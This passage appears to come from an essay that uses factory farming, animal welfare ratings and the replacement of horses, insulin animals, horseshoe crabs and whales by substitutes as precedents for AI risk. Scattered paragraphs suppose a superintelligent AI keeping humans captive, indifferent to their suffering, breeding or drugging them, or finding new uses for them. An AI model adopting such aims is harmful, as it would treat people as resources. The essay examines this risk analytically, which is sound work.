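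Indifference is only part of the explanation. The question is also hard, and the science of animal welfare is young. This uncertainty weakens the outside pressure that helped hens and sows. A shopper who would pay an extra 10 cents to spare an animal that certainly suffers might pay only 2 cents if there were a 20% chance that it suffers. British law has recognized decapods as sentient since 2022, but Elwood says this hasn't changed what people may legally do to them.

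People can consider whether an animal should be farmed before the farming begins. Some American states, for example, have banned octopus farming before any large farm opened there, partly because octopuses are solitary, intelligent and likely to attack one another in confinement. Octopuses are also much more popular with people than shrimp are.

An AI that kept humans would have little doubt that they were sentient, since people can describe their pain. If it were indifferent to their suffering, this knowledge would not change how it treated them. Our uncertainty about whether shrimp are sentient is a closer precedent for digital minds, whose sentience may be even harder to establish.

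### The objection that this is speculation

Some scientists think concern for these animals goes far beyond the evidence. Ben Diggles and colleagues (2024), whose objections Elwood reports, compare research on pain in crustaceans with belief in the tooth fairy. They warn that rules based on so few established facts could endanger food supplies. Elwood replies that many such critics have links to the fishing industry. He answers their complaint about small samples by noting that 13 of his laboratory's experiments used about 92 animals each on average, though sample size doesn't settle how much moral weight to give a shrimp.

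How much farmed shrimp matter relative to chickens depends heavily on guesswork, as two pairs of assumptions show, neither supported by good evidence. About 230 billion farmed shrimp and 19 billion chickens are alive at any one time. If the chance that shrimp are sentient is 50%, and a sentient shrimp's suffering matters as much as a chicken's, the shrimp count as much as 115 billion chickens, six times the number alive. If the chance is 10% and a sentient shrimp's suffering matters a hundredth as much as a chicken's, they count as much as 230 million chickens, about 1% of the number alive.

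The critics are therefore right that shrimp and insects shouldn't dominate an estimate of how much suffering farming causes. Chickens and pigs are enough to establish the precedent without them. Fish deserve more weight than shrimp because the evidence for fish is much stronger.

But protecting an animal doesn't always require knowing its exact moral weight. If hatcheries can breed shrimp just as well without cutting off their eyestalks, even a small chance that shrimp feel pain is reason enough to stop. Ending shrimp farming altogether would need a much stronger case, because people would have to give up far more.

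## Whether farmed animals have lives worth living

Nearly every animal suffers at some time, and many presumably still have lives that are good overall. So farming is a precedent for a fate worse than extinction only if some farmed animals have lives with more bad in them than good. Max Daniel took this to be true of caged hens. People who have tried to check it mostly agree about caged hens, but they disagree with one another about broilers, and many of them think beef cattle live fairly well.

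### What makes a life good or bad

A life worth living contains more good than bad for the one who lives it. Philosophers have three main theories of what counts as good or bad:

- **Feelings.** Only pleasant and unpleasant experiences count, weighted by how intense they are and how long they last. Browning, in *Assessing Measures of Animal Welfare*, calls this a common view in animal welfare science.
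- **Desires.** A life goes well if the one who lives it gets what they want. A hen probably has no opinion about her life as a whole. Bramble (2016), in *The Case Against Meat*, says that the best version of this theory asks what she would want if she were fully informed and more mature, which is hard to guess.
- **A list of goods.** Some things, such as health, company and natural behavior, are good for an animal even if it neither enjoys nor wants them. Yeates (2011), in *Is 'a life worth living' a concept worth having?*, asks why it should matter to an animal, in itself, to behave as its ancestors did.

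On all three theories, a gestation crate makes a sow's life worse, because it hurts her, frustrates her and weakens her body. The theories differ on a pig genetically modified to feel no pain and ignore other pigs, an example that ALAW's *The Farm Animal Welfare Council* (2023) takes from a British report. If only feelings count, this pig's life is worth living as long as it gets some pleasure from its food. If company is good for a pig in itself, this pig lacks something important, however content it is. Most attempts to score animals' lives count only feelings.

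Any score also needs a zero point. Yeates sets it at the absence of all experience, as under a general anesthetic. Surgery without an anesthetic would be worse than feeling nothing, and a life is worth avoiding if, as a whole, it is worse than feeling nothing.

A hen can be treated badly and still have a life worth living. Suppose her life scores +2 on a scale from −10 to 10, where lives above zero are worth living. Her farmer has still treated her badly if better housing would have raised the score to +8. A life can also be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting. If someone rescues a hen after a year in a cage, whether to put her down depends only on her future, which may be good, but her whole life matters in deciding whether to breed more hens for cages.

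### The Farm Animal Welfare Council's three grades

The British report was the work of the Farm Animal Welfare Council, which advised the government. FAWC (2009) proposed judging minimum standards by an animal's quality of life. Ray and Schaffer (2015) quote its three grades:

- An animal has *a life not worth living* if illness, injury or the farming system causes severe distress, frustrates normal behavior, prevents good experiences or debilitates the animal. The farmer should quickly improve its life or kill it humanely.
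- An animal has *a life worth living* if its experiences are good on balance over its lifetime, including the way it dies. Any harm must be necessary, proportionate and minimal.
- An animal has *a good life* if its standard of living is well above the legal minimum, with little disease, a choice of surroundings, few or no mutilations, and opportunities for comfort and pleasure.

The Council gives the example of a lamb castrated without anesthetic. The lamb suffers for a few days, but a long time at pasture can still give it a life worth living.

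The middle grade combines two tests: whether the animal's life is good on balance, and whether any harm it suffers is necessary. A lamb castrated unnecessarily could pass the first test and still fail the second. Only the first test matters for comparing a life with nonexistence. The Council also said that obeying the law should be enough to give an animal a life worth living, but this was a goal for the law and doesn't show that legal farms achieve it.

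### Ratings by species

For *Compassion, by the Pound*, Bailey Norwood rated the welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. Knutsson (2013) published an exchange in which Norwood explained the scores, calling them "little more than judgment calls". He concentrated on what animals feel throughout their lives. Slaughter hardly affected the scores because it is brief, while gestation crates and the hunger of broilers' parents counted heavily because they last for most of an animal's life.

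Browning sets these ratings beside several others:

| | Norwood | Warren | Shields | Norowitz | Savoie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef cattle | +6 | +6 | +2 | +6 | −20 |
| Dairy cows | +4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −34 |
| Pigs raised for meat | −2 | −5 | −5 | −10 | no score |
| Broilers | +3 | −6 | −8 | −13 | −56 |
| Caged hens | −8 | −8 | −7 | −25 | −57 |

The raters used different scales, so only the signs and the order within each column are comparable. All five put caged hens below zero and beef cattle at the top. They disagree about broilers and cage-free hens. Norwood gives cage-free hens +2, while Warren gives them −7.

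Browning objects that such scores come from unreliable and subjective methods, and can include things other than welfare. For example, when scoring eggs, Norwood counted the killing of male chicks against them and said it would count even if the chicks felt no pain, because it seemed barbaric. That is a moral objection to the practice, so it shouldn't affect a score for how hens feel.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, thinks Norwood's scores are far too high. In Tomasik (2009), *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound*, he says he would not want a mildly pleasant life of 45 days if it ended in slaughter. He is right that a painful death weighs more against a six-week life than against one of several years. Norwood tried to allow for this but could not say by how much.

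### What experts and students think about broilers

Espinosa and Treich (2020), in *Animal welfare*, described seven ways of raising a broiler to people in France and asked whether the bird's life was worth living. Scenarios 1 to 4 were intensive farms and 5 and 6 were free-range, with conditions improving at each step. In scenario 7 the chicken died of natural causes at the age of six. The table shows the first scenario in which at least half of each group agreed that the life was worth living:

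| Group | Scenario | Share who agreed | Share for the scenario before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on farm animals | 4, the best intensive farm | 63% | 16% |
| Students | 5, free-range | 53% | 25% |
| Experts on animal ethics | 6, better free-range | 50% | 0% |
| Animal activists | 7, natural death | 71% | 16% |

The experts on farm animals know the most about chickens, but Espinosa and Treich point out that many work directly or indirectly for the industry. Activists are biased in the other direction. Yet even among the farm-animal experts, few agreed that chickens in the three most intensive scenarios have lives worth living. Some of the experts who didn't agree may have been undecided, since they could answer that they neither agreed nor disagreed.

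### Weighing hours of pain against good hours

Grilo (2024), in *Farmed animals may have positive lives now or in a few decades?*, uses the Welfare Footprint estimates of time in pain to calculate whether the animals' lives are positive, rather than relying on an overall impression. Grilo assumes that animals sleep eight hours a day, which counts as zero, and that every waking hour without hurtful or worse pain is good. Grilo then weights each hour by its intensity.

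Grilo's own weights make an hour of disabling pain 10 times as bad as an hour of fully healthy life is good, and an hour of excruciating pain 100,000 times as bad. The other set comes from guesses by Laura Duffy, formerly of Rethink Priorities, and makes them about 5 and 99 times as bad. The results are per year of life, where 1 would be a year of fully healthy life:

| Animal | Grilo's weights | Duffy's weights |
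|---|---|---|
| Caged hen | −0.91 | −0.20 |
| Hen in an aviary | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Fast-growing broiler | −1.29 | −0.24 |
| Slower-growing broiler under the Better Chicken Commitment | +0.004 | −0.02 |
| Farmed shrimp killed in ice slurry | −4.40 | +0.04 |

Caged hens and fast-growing broilers have negative lives under both Grilo's and Duffy's weights. Grilo also lists shrimp as having negative lives, but Duffy's weights put them slightly above zero. The weights are little more than guesses, and Grilo had recently cut the weight for disabling pain to a tenth of its earlier value.

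A simpler calculation shows how much depends on them. The reductions reported in Welfare Footprint Institute's *The Better Chicken Commitment* imply that an average fast-growing broiler spends about 330 hours in hurtful pain, 50 hours in disabling pain and 32 seconds in excruciating pain. Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly* counts 17 waking hours a day, or 714 over 42 days, which leaves about 334 hours for everything else. Suppose that all of those are good, and that an hour of hurtful pain is half as bad as a good hour is good. Then

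balance = 334 − (0.5 × 330) − (50 × *d*) − (0.0089 × *e*),

where *d* and *e* are the weights for an hour of disabling and excruciating pain, and 0.0089 hours is 32 seconds.

| Weight for disabling pain | Weight for excruciating pain | Balance in good hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | +68 |
| 5 | 100 | −82 |
| 2 | 100,000 | −820 |

If excruciating pain has a weight of 100, the answer to whether the bird's life is worth living changes when the weight of disabling pain passes about 3.4. Nobody knows whether the right weight is above or below that. In the last row, 32 seconds of excruciating pain cancel 889 good hours, more than the bird's whole waking life. This seems extreme, but so is excruciating pain, which is defined in humans as pain that many people would rather kill themselves than endure.

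The 32 seconds of excruciating pain is an average across all birds, most of which probably feel none. The institute estimates that a broiler that dies of ascites spends nearly 40 minutes in such pain. Weighting excruciating pain very heavily could therefore make a flock's total welfare negative even if most of its birds had lives worth living.

The assumption that every remaining hour is good is generous. If half of those hours were neutral, the balance would be negative even with disabling pain at a weight of 1. But some of the pains may overlap, which would leave more good hours than the subtraction gives. The Welfare Footprint Institute's *Beyond Suffering* proposes measuring good experiences too, from mild satisfaction, such as basking in the sun, to joy and stronger states. Such measurements could replace the most doubtful number in the calculation.

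### Why beef cattle score higher

The worst things that happen to beef cattle are mostly brief. Faunalytics' *Rating Animals' Quality Of Life* describes a rating in which their lives are largely neutral, interrupted by extreme stress and pain from dehorning, transport and slaughter. Tomasik gives a beef animal's life as 402 days. If it is awake for 16 hours a day, even 100 hours of severe pain would take up less than 2% of its waking life. By contrast, confinement affects a crated sow or a caged hen for as long as it lasts, which for the hen is all day.

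Many cattle also spend much of their lives on pasture, where they can walk, graze and choose their company. Norwood rates the lives of the mothers of beef cattle at +8 and those of the animals raised for slaughter at +6, perhaps because many of the animals raised for slaughter are fattened in feedlots. Grilo guesses that grass-fed cattle have good lives under both sets of weights.

Cattle mostly fare better because grass is cheap feed, and a farmer who relies on it has to let them walk around. This doesn't depend on anything special about cattle. Norwood gives veal calves −8, the same as caged hens. Breeding sows on ordinary farms get −7, while pigs raised with shelter and pasture get +4.

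### Doubts about the negative verdict

In *A Limited Defense of Factory Farming*, political scientist Jonathan Ashbach argues that most factory-farmed animals in the United States probably have lives worth living. He complains that critics list painful procedures and ignore food, company and the value of being alive. To support his view that these lives are worth living, he argues that animals resist death, which suggests that they value their lives. He also finds videos of procedures such as beak trimming less terrible than written descriptions.

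Ashbach admits that an animal may struggle by instinct. This is a serious weakness, because evolution would favor animals that fled from death even if their lives were miserable. Watching videos is also a poor way to measure pain. The lame broilers ate more of the feed with a painkiller in it, which is evidence of pain that a video of them walking could not provide.

He is right that critics should count the good as well as the bad. But he also quotes the philosopher Jack Weir, who thought most food animals, except battery chickens, tethered sows and veal calves, probably feel more pleasure than pain.

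Other skeptics doubt that anyone can judge a whole life. *Extending ideas about animal welfare assessment to include 'quality of life'* argues that unresolved difficulties limit the practical use of such an extension. This is a good reason to distrust scores so close to zero as +0.004 or −0.01, but a weaker reason to doubt the negative result for caged hens, which holds across every rating and both sets of weights above. However, the raters' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they relied on much of the same research and several were animal advocates.

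The caged hen's life is therefore probably not worth living, and the breeding sow's may not be either. It is unclear whether the broiler chicken's is. Even if Norwood's more favorable scores are right, billions of animals have lives not worth living, because most laying hens are in battery cages.

### Does farming benefit animals by creating them?

In 1896 the English writer Leslie Stephen claimed that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", since without it there would be no pigs. The philosopher Nick Zangwill revived the idea in *Our Moral Duty to Eat Meat* (2021). He argued that domestic animals exist because people eat them, so eating meat is a duty where the practice has given animals good lives. He didn't extend this argument to factory farms.

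Henry Salt, an animal rights campaigner, called Stephen's argument "the logic of the larder". Salt replied that a being must exist before anything can be good or bad for it, so pigs that are never born miss nothing. He also pointed out that slave-breeders had made the same excuse.

Bramble develops Salt's reply by arguing that a pig can be better off in one situation than in another only if it has some level of well-being in both, and a pig that never exists has none. A defender of farming could answer that existence then can't be bad for a pig either. Bramble accepts this, but says farmers harm the pig by giving it a worse life than it could have had.

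If Bramble is right, people born into captivity could not be worse off than if they had never been born, however much they suffered. This creates a problem for the phrase "worse than extinction". But their lives could still contain more bad than good. We can also compare whole outcomes, as Sotala and Gloor do, and say that a world full of such lives is worse than an empty one, even if it isn't worse *for* anyone.

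Comparing outcomes also gives Stephen's argument a second chance, because someone who adds up all happiness and suffering will think that a happy pig makes the world better. Espinosa and Treich show what follows if a government maximizes

people's enjoyment of meat − cost of keeping animals + *w* × number of animals × welfare of each.

As *w* rises, the government pays for better conditions. It also wants fewer animals if their lives are bad, and more if their lives are good. In one example, the best number of animals falls until *w* reaches about 0.37 and then rises, because by then better conditions have made the animals' lives worth living. Stephen's argument may therefore support raising animals on good pasture farms, but it counts against keeping them in battery cages.

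Many people reject even the argument for the pasture farm. They think there is a reason not to create bad lives but no matching reason to create good ones. On this view, a miserable pig has a complaint, but a pig that is never bred, however happy it would have been, doesn't exist and so can't have one.

Bramble adds that even a kind farmer harms animals by killing them young. A cow that lived longer might enjoy new things, such as watching her calves grow up. In a later report on education, FAWC noted a widespread opposing view that farm animals lose little from an early, humane death because they can hardly imagine the future.

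### Why humans might fare differently

A broiler chicken doesn't know that it will be slaughtered at six weeks, but a person kept like one would know and might spend otherwise painless days in dread. People who remembered freedom would also grieve for it, and those born in captivity might learn what others once had. The difference is larger still on the desire theory, because captivity would ruin plans that people have for decades ahead.

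The same abilities can also make suffering easier to bear. A person in pain may know that the pain will end, which a hen presumably can't know. People can also comfort one another and hope for rescue.

People also adapt. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues surveyed people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralyzed, and reported in 2011 that 47 of 65 described themselves as happy. This suggests that the hospital patients who rated confinement to bed as worse than death may have been too pessimistic. But unhappy people may have been less likely to answer, and the respondents were being looked after for their own sake, which an indifferent optimizer would not do. People also probably adapt less well to constant pain or hunger than to losing the ability to move.

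Humans could say whether they were glad to be alive, which would be better evidence than anything we have from hens. Their choice to keep living would be weaker evidence, because people also keep living out of fear, duty or hope.

An AI that kept humans might also change them. If dread and grief made people less productive, it would have a reason to breed or drug them to feel less of both. This could make their lives worth living if only feelings determine how well a life goes, but if freedom or understanding also matters, it could make their lives worse, even if none of them minded.

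## Working horses and other animals replaced by a substitute

Farmers still breed hens and pigs because people want eggs and pork. Other animals have lost their usefulness to a substitute, something without feelings that does the same job. The best-documented case is the American farm horse.

In 1910, American farms had more than 24 million horses and mules, according to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. Apart from steam engines, these animals were farmers' only source of power besides their own strength. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, put the peak at 26.7 million in 1918 and the number in 1960 at less than 3 million. The table combines their figures with those of Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the Department of Agriculture:

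| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Share of farm pulling power from tractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | 11% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 88% |
| 1960 | under 3 million | 97% |

Horse numbers fell first in towns. As cars and trucks took over their work, the number of horses kept somewhere other than a farm fell from about 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. Tractors replaced farm horses more slowly because early models could plow but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall, which went on sale in 1924, could do both, and rubber tires made tractors useful for hauling in the 1930s. Until tractors could do every job, a farmer who bought one still needed horses. In 1940, about four-fifths of the farms with tractors also had horses or mules. Southeast AgNet (2026) reports that by the 1954 farm census, tractors outnumbered horses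 and mules, 4.69 million to about 4.1 million.

### When a horse was worth keeping

A horse eats whether or not it works. Each one needed the crop from about three acres a year, and farm horses and mules together ate the output of about 22% of American cropland between 1880 and 1920. They also took time to look after. By 1944, farmers were spending 760 million fewer hours a year on their care than around 1920. A farmer who considered only money would keep a horse as long as

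value of a year's work > cost of a year's feed and care.

Breeding a new horse had to meet a stricter test, because someone had to raise the colt for about three years before it could do a full day's work. If we ignore interest, breeding paid only if

years of work × (value of a year's work − cost of a year's feed and care) > cost of raising the colt.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a horse costs $150 to raise and $100 a year to feed and care for, and that it works for 12 years. If its work is worth $120 a year, it earns $240 more than its keep over its life, which is more than the cost of raising it, so people breed horses. If its work is worth $110 a year, it earns only $120 more than its keep, so nobody breeds them, but an owner still gains $10 a year by keeping a horse. Owners gain by getting rid of their horses only when the work is worth less than $100 a year. As a substitute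 improves, we would therefore expect people to stop breeding the animals well before they stop using them.

American breeders did just that. Olmstead and Rhode divided the price of a grown horse by the cost of raising one. A lasting 10% fall in this ratio led breeders to produce about 7 to 9% fewer colts relative to the size of the herd. By the mid-1920s, when horses still did most of the pulling on farms, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys) in six important breeding states was typically less than a third of the number a decade earlier. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture warned that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year to maintain the herd.

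Horses competed with tractors for decades partly because horses became cheaper. After inflation, a grown horse cost less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915, and feed got cheaper as tractors raised farm output. Caterpillar dealers in California took horses in trade and shipped them to the South to keep them off the local market. But a horse's price can't fall far below zero, and its feed always costs something. *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok 2025) responds to people who expect AI to do to human workers what engines did to horses. It argues that engines were better at practically all of a horse's jobs, and that they made food and transport so cheap that a horse's work no longer paid for its upkeep.

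### What became of the surplus horses

The herd shrank mainly because breeders produced fewer colts, which also raised the average age of horses and mules from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935.

Large-scale slaughter came later. In 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered 18,700 horses and mules, 6% of the number Csorba counted as disappearing from farms. By 1956 the share was 49%, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food. Csorba's yearly figures for 1940 to 1958 add up to about 3.4 million animals slaughtered, while the herd shrank by 11.4 million. These percentages probably overstate the share of horses that became pet food, because Csorba's count of disappearing animals is only the yearly fall in the total and leaves out every horse that died and was replaced by a colt. Plants without federal inspection may have slaughtered some of those horses.

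Many farmers kept horses they hardly used. In 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that worked horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year, and 15% of the animals did no work except perhaps carrying riders. Some cost little to keep on a small farm with spare pasture. Olmstead and Rhode also think that farmers' attachment to their horses slowed the animals' replacement, since more farmers could have sold their old animals for slaughter. These farmers gave some weight to the horses themselves, whereas an indifferent optimizer would have sold each horse as soon as its meat was worth more than its future work.

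The number of horses has since recovered somewhat. In January 1999 the United States had about 5.3 million horses and related animals, a fifth as many as farms had in 1918, and people kept almost all of them for recreation. Tractors can't replace these animals because people who ride for pleasure want a horse.

The tractor also freed about 80 million acres of pasture, mostly for dairy cows and beef cattle, so replacing 23 million draft animals didn't reduce the number of animals on farms by 23 million. This may not have been a bad exchange, since most people who rate animals' lives think beef cattle live fairly well.

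Horses are a case where step 1 of the argument from factory farming stopped being true. Once horses were no longer useful, farmers stopped breeding them rather than keeping millions of them in worse conditions, which left fewer horses that could suffer.

### Insulin from pigs and cattle

People with type 1 diabetes can't make enough of the hormone insulin and die without treatment. In 1921 researchers in Toronto were extracting insulin from dogs' pancreases but couldn't get enough, so they turned to larger animals from a nearby slaughterhouse, according to *Frederick G Banting (1891-1941)*. In January 1922 they treated their first patient, a 14-year-old boy. *Development of insulin and its pharmacology and perioperative use* notes that all insulin for patients came from animals until 1982.

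The substitute was human insulin made by bacteria. According to *Biological and Biosimilar Medicines in Contemporary Pharmacotherapy for Metabolic Syndrome*, scientists at the City of Hope research center and the company Genentech put the genes for human insulin into *E. coli* in 1978, and the FDA approved the product in 1982. The new insulin had a more reliable supply, and it also had a medical advantage because animal insulin had caused immune reactions in some patients. Few companies still make animal insulin for people, according to *Proteomic Changes to the Updated Discovery of Engineered Insulin and Its Analogs*.

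This replacement was nearly complete, but it can't have spared many pigs or cattle, because manufacturers had been using glands from animals that farmers raised for meat. Suppose a pig sells for $200 and its pancreas accounts for $1 of that. Losing the dollar will hardly affect how many pigs farmers raise. The test for keeping an animal must count all its uses, so a substitute greatly reduces the number of animals only if it replaces a use that pays for a large part of their keep, which for pigs is meat.

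### Horseshoe crabs and the slow change of a drug test

Manufacturers test injectable drugs for endotoxins, bacterial toxins that can make patients dangerously ill. The usual test uses horseshoe crab blood, which clots when it touches endotoxin. Companies on the American Atlantic coast catch the crabs, take some of their blood and return them to the sea. Horseshoe crabs are more closely related to spiders than to true crabs, so the evidence that true crabs feel pain may not apply to them.

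In 1997, scientists at the National University of Singapore cloned the gene for factor C, the protein that starts the clotting of horseshoe crab blood, so that laboratories could make it without crabs, according to *Saving the horseshoe crab*. A test using this substitute went on sale in 2003. Yet the number of crabs caught for their blood more than doubled between 2010 and 2024, according to figures in the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission's *Review of the Interstate Fishery Management Plan* (2025).

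| Year | Crabs caught for blood | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 480,914 | 68,746 |
| 2020 | 697,025 | 106,339 |
| 2023 | 1,113,644 | 178,232 |
| 2024 | 1,073,329 | 184,693 |
| 2025 | 1,031,504 | 177,777 |

The estimates include crabs that died during handling and assume that 15% of the bled crabs die after release. Many of the studies behind the 15% didn't follow the best practices for handling crabs, so the true rate may be lower.

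*Atlantic Horseshoe Crabs and Endotoxin Testing* gives several reasons for the slow change. The blood test was widely available and dominated the market, while only one company sold the synthetic one. Drug makers worried about the synthetic test's supply and whether it had been validated well enough. Regulators didn't require them to consider alternatives to tests that use invertebrates. *The yield of Limulus amoebocyte lysate (LAL)* adds that the synthetic test costs more and that some laboratories would have to buy new instruments. That paper promotes a better way to collect crab blood, which may have biased its comparison, but the expense of new instruments is real.

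Some laws also make an exception for bleeding horseshoe crabs. New Jersey bans catching the crabs but allows it for medical testing if they are returned to the same waters otherwise unharmed, according to a petition by the Center for Biological Diversity (2026).

The rules for drug makers have begun to change. The US Pharmacopeia (USP), which sets quality standards for American medicines, added a chapter on the synthetic tests, and the chapter became official in May 2025, according to USP's *Chapter for endotoxin testing using non-animal derived reagents published for early adoption* (2024). In March 2026 the FDA removed some references to the crab-blood test from its guidance to accommodate synthetic ones, though manufacturers must still show that the method works for each product.

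Campaigners thought this was too little. Physicians Committee's *FDA Endotoxin Testing Update Falls Short for Nonanimal Methods* (2026) criticized the guidance for giving companies no clear way to switch. In September the FDA approved a plan that lets one manufacturer switch several biological products, after reviewing it with regulators from Europe, Australia, Canada, Japan and Switzerland. That should make it easier for other companies to get similar plans approved.

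Regulation can't be the whole explanation, because the drug company Eli Lilly has used the synthetic test since 2016, according to Revive & Restore's *USP Approves Endotoxin Testing Using Non Animal Derived Reagents*. A company with an approved drug and a working test has little to gain by switching and must first pay for new validation. MBL's *U.S. Pharmacopeia OKs Synthetic Alternatives to Horseshoe Crab Blood* says synthetic tests could reduce bleeding by as much as 90%, but by 2025 the number of crabs caught had fallen only 7% from its 2023 peak. The FDA's changes came after that, so the figures for 2026 and 2027 will be a better test of whether the new rules matter.

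### Whales after petroleum

According to a popular story, petroleum saved the whales. Americans burned whale oil in lamps until drillers struck oil in Pennsylvania in 1859 and cheap kerosene took over the market. Resilience's *Why Oil Didn't Save the Whales* (2020) points out that people who tell this story are usually arguing that new technology will solve today's overuse of resources too.

*Whale blubber and horse manure* notes that whale oil production fell about a decade before the whaling fleet reached its largest size, so whalers were sending out more ships but finding fewer whales. The Civil War then kept many ships in port, and by the time it ended in 1865, kerosene had taken enough of the market that sending them out again was hardly worth the cost. Kerosene helped to end one kind of whaling, but only after whalers had killed most of the whales they could reach.

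But the reprieve was short. *Why Petroleum Did Not Save the Whales* (York, 2017) argues that fossil fuels ended up increasing whaling. Ships with engines could chase whales that were too fast for sailing crews and hunt in the distant waters around Antarctica. Manufacturers also found new uses for whale oil, such as margarine. Whalers killed far more whales in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, and a few countries were still hunting commercially when the International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend the practice.

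Hunting a whale pays as long as

value of the whale's products > cost of catching it.

Kerosene reduced the value of whale oil, but petroleum also fueled engines that made whales cheaper to hunt, and margarine brought back some of the demand for the oil.

Nobody has to feed a whale or a horseshoe crab, so catching one can be worthwhile even if its use is worth very little. A horse was worth keeping only if its work each year was worth more than its feed. Captive humans would be more like horses, because an AI would have to supply them with food and shelter. Even a modest improvement in a substitute could then make keeping them unprofitable.

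### When a substitute ends the use of an animal

A cheaper substitute usually ends the use it replaces, and the animals become fewer if that use paid for their keep. An owner who keeps an animal only for profit won't go on feeding it at a loss, so we can expect the same result elsewhere, although four well-known cases can't show how often it happens.

Rules that protect patients and the cost of changing a method that already works both contributed to the delay in replacing horseshoe crabs. A superintelligence would not need a regulator's approval to stop using humans for some job, though it too might have equipment that was expensive to replace. Whaling is a less comforting case, because manufacturers found other uses for whale oil after it was no longer needed for lamps. An AI that no longer needed people for their labor might also find another use for them.

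## Cultivated and plant-based meat as substitutes for farmed animals

Tractors could replace horses without resembling them, but a substitute for chicken has to satisfy people who want to eat chicken, as well as being cheap. Competing on price is already hard, because breeders and farmers have spent a century cutting the cost of chicken. The Wageningen researchers estimate that a kilogram of ordinary chicken meat costs about €2.37 to produce.

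Cultivated meat is meat grown from animal cells in tanks. According to *Cultivated meat*, an online model of its costs and adoption, growing it costs about the same for every species, while the prices of ordinary meat vary about fivefold. Cultivated meat could therefore compete with expensive beef long before it competes with chicken. But replacing beef would spare far fewer animals per tonne than replacing chicken, and cattle already seem to have better lives than chickens.

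### Growing meat in a tank

Producers start with animal cells that keep dividing while they float in liquid. The liquid, called the medium, contains sugar, amino acids, salts, vitamins and growth factors, which are proteins that signal cells to divide. As the cells multiply, workers move them into larger and larger vessels.

*Decoding cultured meat manufacturing* (Brenner, Lindermann and colleagues, 2026) models six stages of cell growth, each lasting about five days, from a 100-milliliter flask to a 20,000-liter tank. Machines then separate the cells from the medium, wash them and press them into shape. A batch takes 30.7 days and yields about 2,000 kilograms of something like minced meat. To make a chicken breast, producers would also have to mature the cells into muscle and fat on an edible scaffold, which takes more time and equipment.

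The model probably understates how much food the cells need. Its recipe for one batch contains about 175 kilograms of sugar, amino acids and protein. If cells are 30% dry matter, a 2,000-kilogram batch contains 600 kilograms of it, more than three times the weight of those ingredients.

Larger tanks also have limits, which Humbird (2021) explains in *Scale‐up economics for cultured meat*. Animal cells give off ammonia and carbon dioxide, which slow their growth. Bubbling gas through the tank removes the carbon dioxide, but animal cells have no rigid wall, and hard bubbling or stirring can kill them. In tanks above 20,000 liters, carbon dioxide therefore limits how densely the cells can grow. The whole process also has to be sterile, because the cells divide only about once a day and have no immune system, so faster-growing bacteria could take over a tank.

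### What it costs

Humbird designed a hypothetical factory with 24 tanks of 20,000 liters each. It would cost $328 million and produce 6,800 tonnes of cells a year at $37 a kilogram. Sugar and amino acids account for $19 of the $37, and growth factors for $3. Tanks, buildings and other equipment add $12, and labor, energy and supplies add the remaining $3.

Replacing purified amino acids with broken-down soy protein would reduce the total to $22, though nobody yet makes a soy mixture that could fully replace them. If production grew so large that nutrients cost almost nothing, the total would still be about $16. Cheap medium alone therefore can't make cultivated meat as cheap as chicken. Matching the 120 million tonnes of chicken farmed each year would take about 17,600 such plants, costing $5.8 trillion.

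These estimates assume better cells than producers had. With an unimproved cell line, ammonia would stop growth at 7 grams of cells per liter, instead of the 110 grams in Humbird's design. Protein Report's *The Case for Cultured Meat Has Changed* says that the Open Philanthropy Project, the animal welfare funder now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned the study, so its funding gives little reason to suspect that Humbird wanted a pessimistic answer.

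Newer experiments have outperformed some of Humbird's assumptions. In *Empirical economic analysis shows cost-effective continuous manufacturing of cultivated chicken*, Pasitka, Wissotsky and colleagues (2024) report keeping chicken cells growing for more than 20 days by continually filtering the medium. They reached about 430 grams of cells per liter, well above the 258 grams Humbird treated as the practical maximum, with a medium that cost $0.63 a liter. From these results, they calculated that a 50,000-liter plant could produce chicken for $6.20 a pound, or $13.70 a kilogram.

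However, the facility was hypothetical. *Meating the moment* also notes that the price is for a blend of cells and plants, and that the researchers had ties to the company Believer Meats. The density they measured is good evidence against Humbird's ceiling. The price is weaker evidence because it assumes a large facility would work as well as their experiment did.

CE Delft's *TEA of cultivated meat* (2021) has the widest range of projected costs. According to *Entomoculture*, the projected cost falls from $149 to $5.66 a kilogram after optimistic changes to cell density, cell size, growing time and the price of growth factors. The study used companies' confidential data, so outsiders can't reproduce it.

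Companies also report large cost reductions. In *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic* (2026), Friedrich, a prominent supporter of the technology, calculates that Mosa Meat, which grew out of the work on the first cultivated burger, has reduced its costs to about €8 a pound.

| Estimate | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|
| CE Delft, before the optimistic changes | $149 |
| Humbird, continuous filtering | $51 |
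| Humbird, batches | $37 |
| Humbird, batches fed on cheap soy | $22 |
| Mosa Meat's beef, calculated by Friedrich | about €18 |
| Pasitka and colleagues, blended with plants | $13.70 |
| CE Delft, after the optimistic changes | $5.66 |
| Ordinary farmed chicken | €2.37 |

News of "price parity" often refers to parity with a meat more expensive than chicken. FoodNavigator's *Will cultivated meat soon compete on price?* (2026) reports a consultancy's view that parity means less than €10 a kilogram. That threshold is higher than the price of beef, which was €7.60 a kilogram in February 2026, and about four times the cost of producing chicken.

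### Plant-based meat and protein from microbes

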